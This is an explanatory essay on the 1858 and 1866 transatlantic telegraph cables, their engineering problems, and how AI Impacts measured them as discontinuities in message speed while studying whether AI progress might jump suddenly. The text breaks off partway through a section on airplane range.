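# Transatlantic telegraph cables as a case of discontinuous technological progress

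## The cables of 1858 and 1866 and why AI researchers studied them

The transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866 were the first electrical links between Europe and North America. Before them, a message between the two continents could travel only as fast as a ship. Both cables ran along the sea bed from Valentia, an island off the southwest coast of Ireland, to Newfoundland, and other lines carried the messages on from there. The 1858 cable worked badly for a few weeks and then failed, but the 1866 cable worked well and stayed in service.

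The cables come up in debates about AI because of *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of technologies that may have improved very suddenly. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, compiled it to learn whether AI might also improve suddenly on its way to human-level ability. People disagreed about that, and the history of other technologies offered a starting estimate, which researchers could then adjust using evidence about AI. By April 2020 the collection held 21 case studies, including one on transatlantic messages. The researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, so the collection gives at best a loose upper limit on how often such jumps happen.

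AI Impacts calls such a jump a discontinuity, meaning progress that comes abruptly and far above what the past trend predicted. It measures the size in years. Suppose a quantity has risen by one unit a year for a long time and then rises by 150 units in a single year. That year contains 150 years of progress at the old rate, so the discontinuity is 149 years. Discontinuities of 10 to 100 years count as moderate, and those of at least 100 years count as large. A discontinuity is robust if the researcher judged, without a statistical test, that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall plainly outside it.

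AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* estimates that each of the two telegraph jumps equaled more than a thousand years of progress at the previous rate. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Katja Grace (2020) judged both to be among only ten events in the collection that were large and robust.

### Steamships, land telegraphs and short sea cables

The cables competed with steamships. Vaclav Smil, in *Crossing the Atlantic* (IEEE Spectrum, 2018), put the usual westward passage under sail at six weeks. In 1838 the steamship *Great Western* made it in fifteen and a half days, and by 1848 a Cunard liner had crossed in just under nine. The fastest ships of the later 1850s made about 14 knots (nautical miles per hour). At that speed, the roughly 3,000 nautical miles between Liverpool and New York take nine days.

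On land, people already no longer had to carry messages. Samuel Morse's first American telegraph line opened between Washington and Baltimore in 1844. Seven years later, according to Maher's *A Web Around the World, Part 2* (2022), people could telegraph almost any decent-sized American town east of the Mississippi.

Telegraph lines were harder to run under water, because a bare wire loses its current to the sea. Engineers insulated the wire with gutta-percha, a Malaysian tree sap that softens in heat and sets firm but flexible in the cold. *Degrees Kelvin* (Lindley, 2004) describes how John Brett, a former antiques dealer, laid a wire insulated this way across the English Channel in August 1850. It failed within hours and may never have carried an intelligible word. Brett's second cable, in 1851, was far heavier and worked. A 70-mile line from Dover to Ostend followed in 1853, and a line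 of about 300 miles was laid across the Black Sea in 1855 for the Crimean War. An Atlantic cable had to be more than six times as long as the Black Sea line and lie in deeper water than any earlier cable.

Cyrus Field, a New Yorker who had made a fortune in paper by the age of 34 and knew almost nothing about telegraphy, decided to attempt a transatlantic cable. In January 1854 an engineer named Frederic Gisborne had asked him to back a telegraph line across Newfoundland. Urgent news then took ten days to get from England to New York, and ships could save a day or more by dropping it off at Newfoundland. Merchants and news agencies would pay well for a day's lead. Field looked at his globe and wondered why the line should stop at Newfoundland instead of continuing across the Atlantic. Bruce Hunt's *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable* is the fullest account of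 his attempt.

In 1856 he founded the Atlantic Telegraph Company in London with Brett, the young engineer Charles Bright, and Wildman Whitehouse, a Brighton surgeon who had taken up electrical experiments. They raised £350,000 and promised to have the cable working by the next summer. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel reportedly thought doing the job properly would cost £2 million, which was very close to the eventual total.

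### Five attempts

*A Wire Across the Ocean* (American Scientist, 2015) counts five attempts by Field to lay a transatlantic cable: one in 1857, two in 1858, and one each in 1865 and 1866. No ship in 1857 could hold the whole cable, so the American frigate *Niagara* and the British warship *Agamemnon* each carried half. The *Niagara* started from Ireland, and the cable snapped while the ship was still in sight of land. The crew set out again and laid 335 miles, but lost the cable for good on August 11 when a workman failed to ease a brake in time.

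In June 1858 the ships began laying cable from mid-ocean, after a gale that nearly capsized the *Agamemnon*. They lost the connection three times in four days. The chairman of the board wanted to sell the remaining cable and close the company. Field and another director, Curtis Lampson, won a vote for one more try, and on August 5 the two ships reached Newfoundland and Ireland with an unbroken cable between them.

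The first readable words from Newfoundland, "Repeat, please," arrived five days later. On August 16 the operators at Valentia began sending a 98-word greeting from Queen Victoria to President James Buchanan, which took about 16 hours. Buchanan's 149-word reply took 10. The 16 hours included interruptions by a crew Whitehouse had sent to lift and inspect the cable in the harbor. Hunt puts the actual sending time at far less, but gives no figure. On August 31 the British government used the cable to stop two regiments in Canada from sailing to India, where it no longer needed them, and saved about £50,000.

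Writers disagree about how long the 1858 cable worked, probably because they count from and to different dates. The first readable words came through on August 10, and after September 1 only isolated words did, a span of just over three weeks. Counting from the landing on August 5 gives nearly four weeks, and American Scientist gives four, with 400 messages sent. AI Impacts gives six weeks, a figure taken from a 2008 article by the engineer Mischa Schwartz. That figure fits only if the count runs to the middle of September, when William Thomson, the Glasgow physicist who later became Lord Kelvin, was still trying to revive the cable and getting an occasional flicker.

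The failure left many people convinced that the messages had been a fraud. The American Civil War followed, and Field did not attempt another cable until 1865. By then he had the use of the *Great Eastern*, Brunel's giant and unprofitable liner, which could carry the entire cable. The ship had laid about 1,200 miles when the cable broke and its end sank. The crew grappled for it four times, for days at a stretch, and gave up. In July 1866 the ship set out with a new cable and reached Heart's Content, Newfoundland, with few problems. It then went back for the lost cable of 1865. After thirty tries the crew raised it, spliced on a new length, and brought a second working line ashore.

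### Why long cables were slow

A transatlantic cable also had to carry a readable signal once it was laid. Operators on the early cables to Belgium and Ireland had noticed that a sharp pulse of current arrived late and spread out, an effect called signal retardation. If an operator sent too fast, the dots and dashes blurred together, so the only remedy was to send more slowly.

In 1854, Michael Faraday found why signals through submerged cables were delayed and blurred. A submerged cable stores electricity as well as conducting it, because only a thin layer of gutta-percha insulation separates its copper core from the seawater, which also conducts. Lindley reports that Faraday compared the cable to a Leyden jar, a glass jar with metal foil inside and out that laboratories used to hold charge. Current entering the cable has to charge it before much of the current reaches the other end, and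 the cable has to discharge before the next signal can come through cleanly.

Thomson worked out the mathematics that October, in letters to his friend George Stokes. His result, as Hunt (1996), in *Scientists, engineers and Wildman Whitehouse*, puts it, was that retardation depends on the cable's total resistance multiplied by its total capacitance (the charge it stores per volt). Let each mile have resistance r and capacitance c. The current must pass through every mile in turn, so a cable of L miles has resistance r × L. Every mile also adds to the store, so the capacitance is c × L. Multiplied together:

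delay ∝ (r × L) × (c × L) = r × c × L²

The length comes in twice because a longer cable has more store to fill and fills it through more wire.

In round numbers, for illustration, a cable might have 10 ohms of resistance and 0.3 microfarads of capacitance per mile. A 100-mile cable would then have 1,000 ohms and 30 microfarads, and their product is 0.03 seconds. A 2,000-mile cable would have 20,000 ohms and 600 microfarads, and the product is 12 seconds. Making the cable 20 times as long therefore makes the delay 400 times as great. An operator doesn't need to wait the full 12 seconds, because a sensitive receiver responds to the first small part of the rising current. But with the same sending method and the same receiver, the wait still grows as the square of the length.

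In 1855 Thomson applied this to the Black Sea line, which carried no more than five words a minute. An Atlantic cable of the same thickness and six times the length would have 36 times the retardation. To match even the Black Sea speed, it would have to be six times as thick, with 36 times as much copper and gutta-percha in every mile, which no company could have paid for. (Capacitance per mile depends on the ratio of the outer diameter to the inner one, so scaling up both doesn't change it, while resistance falls to one thirty-sixth.)

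### Thomson against Whitehouse

Whitehouse called Thomson's law "a fiction of the schools" and disputed it with experiments. In 1856 he reported delays of 0.08 seconds through 83 miles of wire, 0.79 seconds through 498 miles and 1.42 seconds through 1,020 miles. Between 83 and 498 miles, the length rose sixfold and the delay about tenfold, whereas a law of squares predicted a 36-fold increase. He also found that doubling a wire from 500 miles to just over 1,000 cut the number of distinct pulses it could carry from 350 to 270, while the law predicted fewer than 90. When he sent the current along three wires at once to imitate a thicker wire, the delay got worse.

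Thomson had good replies to most of this. The simple square law applies only under particular conditions of sending and receiving, and he argued that the measurements agreed with the full theory once one allowed for Whitehouse's batteries and instruments. Three separately insulated wires are also not equivalent to one thick wire, because together they have a third of the resistance of a single wire but roughly three times the capacitance, so the product of the two stays about the same.

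But Thomson also revised his view of the Black Sea line. He had blamed retardation for its slowness, until new measurements persuaded him that it could have carried about 100 words a minute with better instruments. By the same reasoning, an Atlantic cable of ordinary thickness could carry one letter every 3.5 seconds, or 200 messages of 20 words a day, and this rate of nearly three words a minute was enough to make money. Whitehouse treated Thomson's letter as an admission of defeat. A month later Thomson joined the company's board.

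Hunt, who used the company's minute book, reports that Field, Brett and an iron dealer named Charles Tupper took ten days to choose the cable's core, which had 107 pounds of copper per nautical mile. None of them was an expert on cable design. Whitehouse preferred a sample with somewhat thicker gutta-percha. He later said that he had asked for three more months of testing and that Field had replied "Pooh, nonsense." In the popular version of the story, Whitehouse insisted on too thin a cable. PBS blames him for the 107-pound core and says that Bright and Thomson wanted 392 pounds, and Maher also attributes the design to him. Bright later said that the 392 pounds was his own proposal. Thomson knew that more copper would give a faster cable, but thought the thin one a fair choice for a first attempt on that budget. Whitehouse does bear some blame for the mistaken idea that thin wires retard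 signals less than thick ones, but Faraday made the same error in public, and Field readily quoted him.

The two men differed more sharply over their instruments. Whitehouse wanted to record messages automatically with a relay, an electromagnetic switch that needs a fairly strong current, so he built enormous induction coils to supply that current. Thomson instead made a receiver that could detect very weak currents. In his mirror galvanometer, the current turns a tiny magnet with a mirror attached, and the mirror reflects a beam of light that acts as a long, weightless pointer, moving a spot across a screen.

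### What high voltage did to the first cable

The relays failed in service. The longest complete word Valentia ever received on one was "be," and within days its operators had switched to the mirror galvanometer. Meanwhile, both stations were sending with Whitehouse's five-foot coils. Linda Hall Library's *E. O. Wildman Whitehouse* gives the usual figure of perhaps 2,000 volts and reports that an 1861 inquiry held the coils responsible for the cable's failure. Hunt found that the histories giving this voltage cite no basis for it. Cromwell Varley, an engineer who tested the coils at Valentia, estimated from the length of their sparks that they produced the equivalent of just over 10,000 to 15,000 volts.

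Such a voltage damages a cable where the insulation is already weak. Current breaks through the weak spot into the sea and enlarges the flaw. The 1858 cable had many places where the insulation could have been weak. Part of the cable had lain in the sun at Greenwich during a heat wave, which melted the gutta-percha insulation and let the copper sag off center. Most of the cable had then spent a winter in open sheds, where Whitehouse's staff repeatedly cut and spliced it for tests.

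Hunt concludes that Whitehouse's coils most likely worsened a cable that was already faulty, and the evidence does not support much more than that. Thomson's tests put the fault 200 to 400 miles west of Valentia, probably too deep to repair. American Scientist's account, in which Whitehouse roasted the cable and it never worked again, is too simple. He used the coils steadily at Valentia for only a few days and had largely put them aside by about August 11, before the Queen's message, although Newfoundland kept using its coils for longer. The board dismissed him on August 17 for disobeying orders, and the cable carried messages for two more weeks, most of that time under Thomson.

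A fault on the Irish side also explains why Newfoundland had so much more trouble reading signals than Valentia did. Hunt gives the example of a fault ten miles from Ireland with the same resistance as ten miles of cable. Current from Newfoundland splits evenly there, so half of it reaches Valentia. Most of the current from Ireland escapes through the fault into the sea, because the other path is 2,000 miles of wire, and only about one part in 200 continues to Newfoundland. The Queen's message traveled in this weaker direction, to operators watching an ordinary needle that moved half a degree with each pulse. Buchanan's reply went to Valentia, where it was received on a mirror galvanometer.

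### The two cables compared

The 1866 cable contained nearly three times as much copper as the 1858 cable and much more insulation. Grace notes that it was about twice as heavy overall.

| | 1858 | 1866 |
|---|---|---|
| Copper per nautical mile | 107 lb | 300 lb |
| Gutta-percha per nautical mile | about 260 lb | 400 lb |
| Receiving instrument | Relay at first; then mirror galvanometer in Ireland, needle galvanometer in Newfoundland until August 22 | Mirror galvanometer |
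| Words per minute | 0.1 (Queen's message), 0.25 (Buchanan's reply) | about 8 |

The increase from a tenth of a word per minute to eight is a factor of 80. Hunt does not divide that gain among its causes, but some of his figures allow a rough estimate. In the summer of 1857, with the cable still coiled aboard the two ships, Morse watched Whitehouse's apparatus send twenty words through all 2,500 miles of it in sixteen minutes, or 1.25 words a minute. Most of the same cable went into the sea a year later. So the thin core, before its worst damage and with Whitehouse's own instruments, had carried words about twelve times faster than it carried the Queen's message. That part of the gain reflects the fault, the interruption in the harbor, and two stations still learning how to work the line, rather than a thicker wire.

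Thomson calculated that an ordinary core with good apparatus could carry nearly three words a minute, which suggests that better sending and receiving contributed a further factor of about two. This is the weakest step in the estimate, because he never demonstrated that rate on the 1858 cable.

The heavier core can account for the increase from three words a minute to eight, a little under a threefold gain. The extra copper cut resistance per mile to just over a third. The insulation grew less than the copper did, which raised capacitance per mile by perhaps a quarter, but purer copper roughly made up for that. In 1857 Thomson had discovered that some commercial copper wire conducted nearly twice as well as other wire sold as equally good, and he pushed the company into testing what it bought. The tested wire conducted 28 to 30 percent better than the average. If the 1866 copper was as good,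 retardation over the same distance fell to about a third of its earlier value. The largest share of the 80-fold gain would then have come from having a sound cable and operators who could use it, and the second largest from the thicker core.

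## How AI Impacts measured the two jumps

AI Impacts used message speed, in knots, because words per minute can't be used to compare a cable with a ship. Message speed is the distance across the Atlantic divided by the time needed to deliver a 140-character message. The researchers had to fix a length because a cable takes longer to deliver a longer message, while a ship carries a letter of any length at the same speed. They call their choice of length somewhat arbitrary.

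AI Impacts counted only real systems that could have carried a message of the chosen length, whether or not anyone sent one. The measure leaves out time spent on land and in port. The historian Gillian Cookson, in *The Transatlantic Telegraph Cable*, estimates that before 1858 a dispatch took perhaps twelve days one way by the fastest combination of inland telegraph and steamer. That is about three days more than a 14-knot ship needed between Liverpool and New York.

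AI Impacts took its data from various online sources and did not vet them thoroughly. Until 1858 the fastest messages traveled with the fastest passengers, so it used the ship speeds from its *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel*. From 1841 these speeds follow the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the passenger liner with the highest average speed in regular Atlantic service. Shipping lines seem to have wanted the title, so there are many records and they are probably fairly complete, although some other kind of vessel may have been faster.

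AI Impacts looked for jumps only in 1492–1493 and from 1841 to 1928. For most of the years between those periods, it had a database of more than 36,000 slave-ship voyages, only three of which set records. All three were so much faster than the other voyages that they may be data errors.

### The speeds of the two cables

AI Impacts gives a speed of 455 knots for the 1858 cable and 35,381 knots for the 1866 cable. The first figure seems to come from the Queen's message, which took about ten minutes a word according to PBS's *How the Early Cable Was Used*. At that rate, a 140-character message of about 25 words would take 4.2 hours. A message travelling at 455 knots would cover about 1,900 nautical miles in that time, roughly the length of the cable.

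The second figure fits too. At 35,381 knots, covering 1,900 nautical miles takes a little over three minutes. Sending 25 words in that time works out to about eight words a minute, which was the 1866 cable's transmission rate.

The figure of 455 knots is probably too low, because the Queen's message was interrupted and went in the cable's weaker direction. At the pace of Buchanan's reply (143 words by Cookson's count, rather than 149), 140 characters would take an hour and three-quarters, which gives a speed of about 1,100 knots. The reply is arguably the better basis, because AI Impacts set out to record the fastest system at each date.

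### The 1858 jump

AI Impacts measured each jump by dividing the new gain by the past yearly rate of progress, then subtracting the years since the previous record, as described in its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*.

For the first cable, the past trend is the progress of steamships. The record stood at 10.98 knots in the summer of 1841 and at 14.15 knots in the summer of 1856, fifteen years later:

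(14.15 − 10.98) ÷ 15 = 0.211 knots a year

The cable then raised the record from 14.15 to 455 knots, a gain of about 441 knots:

441 ÷ 0.211 ≈ 2,085 years

Subtracting the two years that had passed since the 1856 record leaves a discontinuity of 2,083 years. The published figure is 2,085, which matches the result before that subtraction.

The four-digit result is more precise than the method justifies. AI Impacts calculates the past rate from the first and last points of a trend instead of fitting a line to all the points, so an error in either end point directly changes the result. If the 1841 record had been half a knot higher, the same calculation would give about 2,475 years.

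The starting date matters much more. Columbus averaged 5.8 knots on his second voyage, in 1493. A line from that voyage to the 1856 steamship rises by only 0.023 knots a year, which puts the 1858 cable about 19,000 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts did not publish that figure. Its trend starts in 1841, which makes the jump much smaller, but it had a good reason to start there. Steamships were improving much faster than sailing ships had, so the recent rate was the better guide to future progress.

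### The 1866 jump

The second cable raised message speed 78-fold, from 455 to 35,381 knots, while the first had raised it only 32-fold. Yet AI Impacts gives the second cable fewer years, because by then the first cable was part of the past trend. The line now runs from the steamship of 1841 to the cable of 1858:

(455 − 10.98) ÷ 17 ≈ 26 knots a year

At about 26 knots a year, the gain of about 34,900 knots equals some 1,337 years of progress. Subtracting the eight years between the cables leaves 1,329, though the published figure is 1,335. A year of past progress is 0.2 knots in the first calculation and 26 knots in the second, so adding the two results makes no sense.

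The line still starts in 1841 because AI Impacts usually begins a new, faster trend only at the third point, after two jumps in a row. This is a sensible precaution, since one extreme point may be a fluke, but it has a large effect here. If the new trend had begun with the last steamship record in 1856, the expected rate would have been about 220 knots a year and the 1866 jump only about 150 years. The rule also helps explain why the better cables of later decades do not appear as discontinuities. By then two jumps had occurred, and the new trend was rising by thousands of knots a year.

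### A straight line or a curve

All of these sums assume a linear trend, in which ships gain the same number of knots each year. An exponential trend, in which they gain the same percentage each year, gives much smaller jumps. From 1841 to 1856 the steamship record grew by about 1.7 percent a year. At that rate a 32-fold increase takes 205 years:

ln(455 ÷ 14.15) ÷ ln(1.017) ≈ 205

Subtracting two years leaves 203 years. For the second cable, the past trend runs from 10.98 to 455 knots in 17 years, or about 24.5 percent a year. At that rate, a 78-fold increase takes just under 20 years. Eight of those years had passed, so the discontinuity is only 12 years.

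AI Impacts did not publish the exponential results separately, but they agree with averages that it did calculate. The researchers gave the exponential trend a weight of 0.35 and the linear trend the remaining 0.65, as a judgment of how well each fitted:

1858: 0.65 × 2,083 + 0.35 × 203 ≈ 1,425 years

1866: 0.65 × 1,329 + 0.35 × 12 ≈ 868 years

These are the project's own weighted averages, while the headline figures use only the trend shape that was given more weight. The first cable is a large discontinuity whether the earlier trend is treated as a straight line or a curve. The second is large with a straight line but barely moderate with a curve.

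The AI Impacts post *Description vs simulated prediction* explains that nobody in the 1850s could have told whether steamship progress was linear or exponential, and that later crossings showed it to be linear. In the project's ship data, a straight line through the 1841 and 1856 records predicts 25.4 knots for 1909, and an exponential curve predicts 34.7. The actual record in 1909 was 26.1 knots.

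So 2,083 years fairly describes what happened, given the 455 knots. A forecaster in 1857 might reasonably have drawn the curve, and would have been off by about 200 years. The post defends AI Impacts' choice to describe the past rather than simulate old forecasts, partly on the grounds that a simulation requires guessing what an imaginary forecaster would have thought.

The linear result also depends on expressing progress as speed. The same data can be expressed as the hours needed to cover 1,900 nautical miles. Steamships cut that time from about 173 hours in 1841 to 134 in 1856, or 2.6 hours a year. The first cable's 4.2 hours is then only about 48 years ahead of the trend, and the 1866 cable is not a discontinuity, because a straight line continued through the first cable would have reached zero hours before 1866. AI Impacts did not make this calculation, and a straight line in hours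 is a poor model of ships, since it would reach zero hours by 1908. The exponential results are the same for hours as for knots, because doubling the speed halves the time.

### Leaving out the failed cable

The 1858 cable had been out of service for almost eight years when the *Great Eastern* landed its successor. In early July 1866, the fastest way to send a message to America was again by ship. One could therefore argue for measuring the second cable against ships alone.

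The rise from 14.15 to 35,381 knots equals about 167,000 years of steamship progress on a linear trend and about 450 years on an exponential one. Including the first cable gives much lower results of 1,329 and 12 years, respectively. The table lists these results with the other variations. AI Impacts did not publish any of the results below the first row.

| Years of discontinuity | 1858, linear | 1858, exponential | 1866, linear | 1866, exponential |
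|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' choices | 2,083 | 203 | 1,329 | 12 |
| Buchanan's reply sets the 1858 speed | 5,100 | 255 | 530 | 5 |
| Past trend starts in 1493 | 19,000 | 1,400 | 28,000 | 360 |
| New trend starts in 1856 | same as first row | same as first row | 150 | none |
| 1858 cable left out | does not apply | does not apply | 167,000 | 450 |

The first cable is a large discontinuity in every calculation. Estimates for the second range from no discontinuity to 167,000 years of progress at the previous rate, depending mostly on how much weight is given to the first cable, which failed. Using Buchanan's reply to estimate the first cable's speed makes the first jump larger and the second smaller, because a faster first cable also steepens the trend against which the second is measured.

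*Description vs simulated prediction* raises a more basic doubt about the 1866 figure. The first cable worked very badly, and the second worked about as well as a good telegraph cable of the time. A sensible forecaster in 1860 would have asked how long it would take to get an ordinary cable working across the Atlantic, and when someone would pay for another expedition, rather than extrapolating from past records. The post accepts the trend calculation as a description of how the record moved, but notes that it leaves out much of what people at the time knew.

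### Why the cables count as robust and Columbus does not

AI Impacts found a third jump in message speed, of 1,465 years, between Columbus's first voyage in 1492 and his second in 1493. This jump was larger than the one it found for the 1866 cable. Grace judged the jumps from both cables to be robust but left out the one from Columbus's voyages.

Columbus's first crossing averaged 3.3 knots and his second 5.8. The past trend had two points, the first voyage and an estimate of 2.7 knots for around the year 1000. Speed rose by only about half a knot in the five centuries between them, so almost any improvement would have equaled a great many years of progress at the past rate. The figure of 1,465 years assumes exponential growth, and a linear trend gives about 2,200. AI Impacts doubts that technology had much to do with the gain. Crossing times vary with luck, the crew had learned from the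 first trip, and on the second voyage Columbus reached his intended destination. If people had been crossing regularly before 1492, his first voyage would probably not have been a record.

The twelve data points before the first cable span fifteen years, during which ships became about three knots faster. No plausible line or curve through those points comes near 455 knots in 1858.

The second cable, laid in 1866, is a weaker case because it came directly after another jump. Grace declined to call Egypt's Meidum Pyramid a robust discontinuity, although it represented more than a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate, because it directly followed the jump made by the Pyramid of Djoser and the trend after that jump was unclear. Her rule is that a jump from an unclear trend must be larger to count. The second cable was 78 times as fast as the first, whereas Meidum was only about one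 and a half times as tall as Djoser. Grace expected the data to contain errors, but said she would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the large robust events.

### The objection to counting in years

A year of progress is a larger advance in a fast-moving field than in a slow one. Critics can therefore object that measuring jumps in years overstates those in slow fields and understates those in fast ones.

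In 1569 Beauvais Cathedral became the tallest freestanding structure by about two meters. AI Impacts counts this as a large discontinuity because progress had been so slow that two meters equaled 138 years of progress at the earlier rate. In 1999 physicists slowed light in a medium nearly 6,000 times more than anyone had before, but this counts as 37 years because the previous record was itself a large, recent improvement. Land speed records went from gaining 1.8 miles per hour a year to gaining 164 around the arrival of jet-propelled cars. Yet AI Impacts found no discontinuity of even ten years when it measured the records against a single straight line, because the new records followed one another so closely.

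Image recognition has also improved quickly. In the first two years of the annual ImageNet contest, every program mislabeled at least 25 percent of the images. In 2012 a program called AlexNet mislabeled 16.4 percent. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts this at less than ten years ahead of the trend, whether one uses the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse, though the only trend available for comparison covered only two years.

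The objection also applies to the 1858 cable. In 1957, intercontinental missiles raised the speed at which a weapon could cross the Atlantic from 288 to about 10,000 knots, a 35-fold increase. The cable's increase in message speed was slightly smaller, at 32-fold, but AI Impacts counts it as 2,083 years of progress and the missile's as only about 500. Much of the difference arises because aircraft, which preceded the missile, had been gaining about 18 knots a year, while steamships, which preceded the cable, had been gaining a fifth of a knot a year.

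AI Impacts measured the jumps in years because it wanted to know how early progress arrives. Someone who must prepare for a new technology needs to know how much time they might lose. A 32-fold improvement takes away little preparation time if it was due next year anyway, but all of it if it seemed centuries off. AI Impacts also recorded the size of each change, as how many times larger each new value was than the last, and by that measure the 1866 cable made the bigger jump.

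The robustness check partly solves the problem because it can remove inflated jumps. Grace did not count Beauvais Cathedral as robust, and a slow trend alone was not enough to get Columbus onto her list. But the check applies only to jumps already calculated at ten years or more, so it cannot recover one that a fast trend has hidden.

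## Why message speed jumped when other measures of communication did not

The size of the 1858 jump depends on the length of the message. AI Impacts used a message of 140 characters, or about 25 words, which favored the first cable because it transmitted slowly. A ship would have delivered a long enough message sooner.

Grace puts that length at about 1,400 words. The Queen's 98 words took 16 hours, a rate of 6.1 words an hour, and a voyage of nine and a half days lasts 228 hours:

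6.1 × 228 ≈ 1,400 words

Buchanan's reply went faster, at 149 words in 10 hours, according to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018). At that rate, a ship would have been quicker only for messages longer than about 3,400 words. The 1866 cable carried eight words a minute, or 480 an hour, which raised the break-even length to about 110,000 words.

The price ruled out such messages anyway. According to Laakso's *Across the Oceans* (2007), a telegram at first cost £20 for 20 words and £1 for each further word. At that price, 110,000 words would have cost about £110,000, almost a third of what Field's company raised for the first cable. Pingdom's *Transatlantic cable handled 8 words a minute in 1866* gives $10 a word with a minimum of ten words. Since £20 was worth roughly $100 in gold, the two sources give about the same minimum charge but differ on how many words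 it bought. The price fell to four shillings a word by 1872 and one shilling by 1888.

A longer message also shrinks the discontinuity. At the Queen's rate, 500 words would have taken about 82 hours, which works out to 23 knots over the cable's 1,900 nautical miles. AI Impacts' linear method then gives a jump of about 41 years, compared with the 2,085 it published for 140 characters. The first cable counts as a large discontinuity only for messages shorter than about 325 words, and beyond about 820 words it was slower in knots than a steamship. (This limit is lower than Grace's because the ship covered 3,000 nautical miles in its nine days, so a cable message that took equally long had a lower speed.)

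### Capacity instead of delay

Message speed measures delay. Engineers often care more about capacity, and they rate a link by its bandwidth-distance product, the information it carries per second multiplied by the distance. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no jump of more than ten years' progress in this product between 1840 and 2015.

Whether any technology stands out depends on the curve used to represent past progress. A quantity growing exponentially multiplies by the same factor in every period. In double exponential growth the factor keeps rising, as in the series 10, 100, 10,000, 100,000,000, where each number is the square of the one before. AI Impacts judged that a double exponential fitted the data better, and no technology stands out against that curve. Optical fiber is 27 years ahead of a plain exponential trend, and the next two or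 three technologies may also be well ahead of it, depending on where one divides the data.

A steeper curve will always account for some jumps, so the good fit alone is not very convincing. AI Impacts has a better argument from the hardware. Its data came from a published chart that shows only broad types of system, not the smaller improvements between them. The best coaxial cable of 1975 carried 274 million bits per second, with about a kilometer between the repeaters that boosted the signal. The first commercial fiber system carried 45 million bits per second, with up to ten kilometers between repeaters. Multiplying rate by spacing gives 274 for the coaxial cable and 450 for the fiber, so fiber was at first less than twice as good by this measure. At the growth rate of the time, about 11 percent a year, doubling took about six years.

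AI Impacts warned in January 2023 that this study contains errors it has not yet corrected, though it thinks they probably don't affect the conclusion. Correcting them may change the 27-year figure in particular.

The study also can't show how the 1858 cable compared with the mail, because it covers only telecommunications. A rough calculation suggests that the cable was no advance in capacity. If a steamer carried 10,000 letters of 140 words each, the 1858 cable would have taken 26 years to send them, working day and night at the speed of the Queen's message. The 1866 cable would have taken about four months.

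Measured by speed times distance, the first Atlantic cable did poorly even against older undersea telegraphs. The Black Sea line of 1855 carried up to five words a minute over about 300 miles, or 1,500 word-miles a minute. The Atlantic cable of 1858 carried a tenth of a word a minute over about 2,000 miles, or only 200 word-miles a minute (500 at the pace of Buchanan's reply). The 1866 cable reached 16,000, about ten times the Black Sea figure from eleven years earlier. That growth was rapid, but far smaller than the jump in message speed.

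### Message speed on any route

The Atlantic measure also excludes every telegraph that did not cross the ocean. AI Impacts expected this to make a jump more likely, since a narrow measure leaves out technologies that work only on land or over short distances. One such technology was the semaphore telegraph, in which operators relayed visual signals along a chain of towers.

If the measure included every route, the 1858 cable would not have set a record. At five words a minute, the Black Sea line could deliver a 25-word message over 300 miles in five minutes. That is about 3,100 knots, nearly seven times the 455 knots of the first Atlantic cable. The big jump in message speed had come earlier, when telegraphs replaced horses. The Victorian Web gives the record for a mail coach between London and Glasgow as 12 miles per hour, about as fast as an Atlantic steamer of 1841. AI Impacts' study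 covers only the ocean crossing, so it does not measure the earlier jump on land.

News often traveled by several means, and its speed over the whole journey changed more gradually. *Speed of Information Travel to London, 1798-1914* (2009) reproduces a table from Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* (2006) that shows how long reports of major events took to reach London. News of the Battle of the Nile in 1798 traveled at an average of 1.4 miles per hour, news of the Charge of the Light Brigade in 1854 at 4, and news of Abraham Lincoln's assassination in 1865 at 12. In 1867, with the Atlantic cable working, news of Archduke Maximilian's execution in Mexico still took 12 days, at 19 miles per hour, probably because it first had to reach a telegraph office. News of an assassination in St. Petersburg traveled at 119 miles per hour in 1881, and news of a Japanese earthquake at 246 in 1891.

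These eleven events happened on different routes, so we can't use them to date the change precisely. London already had a telegraph connection to St. Petersburg by 1857, so the speed recorded for 1881 may have been possible long before. But the table shows why one new cable made a smaller difference to the speed of news than to message speed. The cable replaced only one part of a journey, and other parts had already become faster. The steamer that brought the report of Lincoln's death dropped it at a telegraph station in the north of Ireland, and it reached London two hours later. Laakso describes similar arrangements in North America, where Cunard steamers left dispatches at Halifax to be telegraphed ahead to New York.

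The historian Kaukiainen's *Shrinking the world* (2001) found that the time news took to reach places around the world fell to about a third between 1820 and 1860, before there was any lasting ocean cable. He used *Lloyd's List*, a London shipping newspaper, to count the days between a ship's arrival in a foreign port and the report of that arrival in London. Laakso gives Kaukiainen's figures for six ports.

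| Days for news to reach London from | 1820 | 1860 | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 23 | 10 | 13 |
| Barbados | 38 | 20 | 18 |
| Buenos Aires | 72 | 40 | 32 |
| Valparaíso | 109 | 49 | 60 |
| Bombay | 121 | 25 | 96 |
| Calcutta | 128 | 35 | 93 |

Steamships account for much of the gain, along with regular sailings, better mail coaches and, later, railways. Kaukiainen concludes that on most routes these improvements saved more days than the telegraph did afterward. On four of the six routes in the table, even an instant message could not have saved as many days, because fewer days remained in 1860 than had already been saved.

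The time news took to arrive from New York fell by 13 days in the 40 years to 1860, or about a third of a day per year. At that rate, a fall from ten days to one in 1866 would equal about 28 years of progress, or 22 after subtracting the six years since 1860. This estimate is crude because the trend is based on only two points, but it makes the cable a moderate discontinuity. The improvement is more striking as a ratio, since the cable cut the delay by about nine-tenths, while the earlier improvements cut it by a little more than half.

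### The range needed to cross an ocean

Grace explains two other jumps on the Atlantic by a threshold, a minimum that a technology must reach before it counts on a measure. The first is the nonstop flight of 1919. The Wright brothers' airplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But early airplanes flew hundreds of feet, and a crossing took at least 1,600 miles. Airplanes needed 16 years to gain that range, and in that time their speed increased much more quickly than that of ships. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in a converted bomber, they averaged 106 knots, about four times the liner record. AI Impacts counts this as 351 years of progress, although airplanes may have improved steadily.

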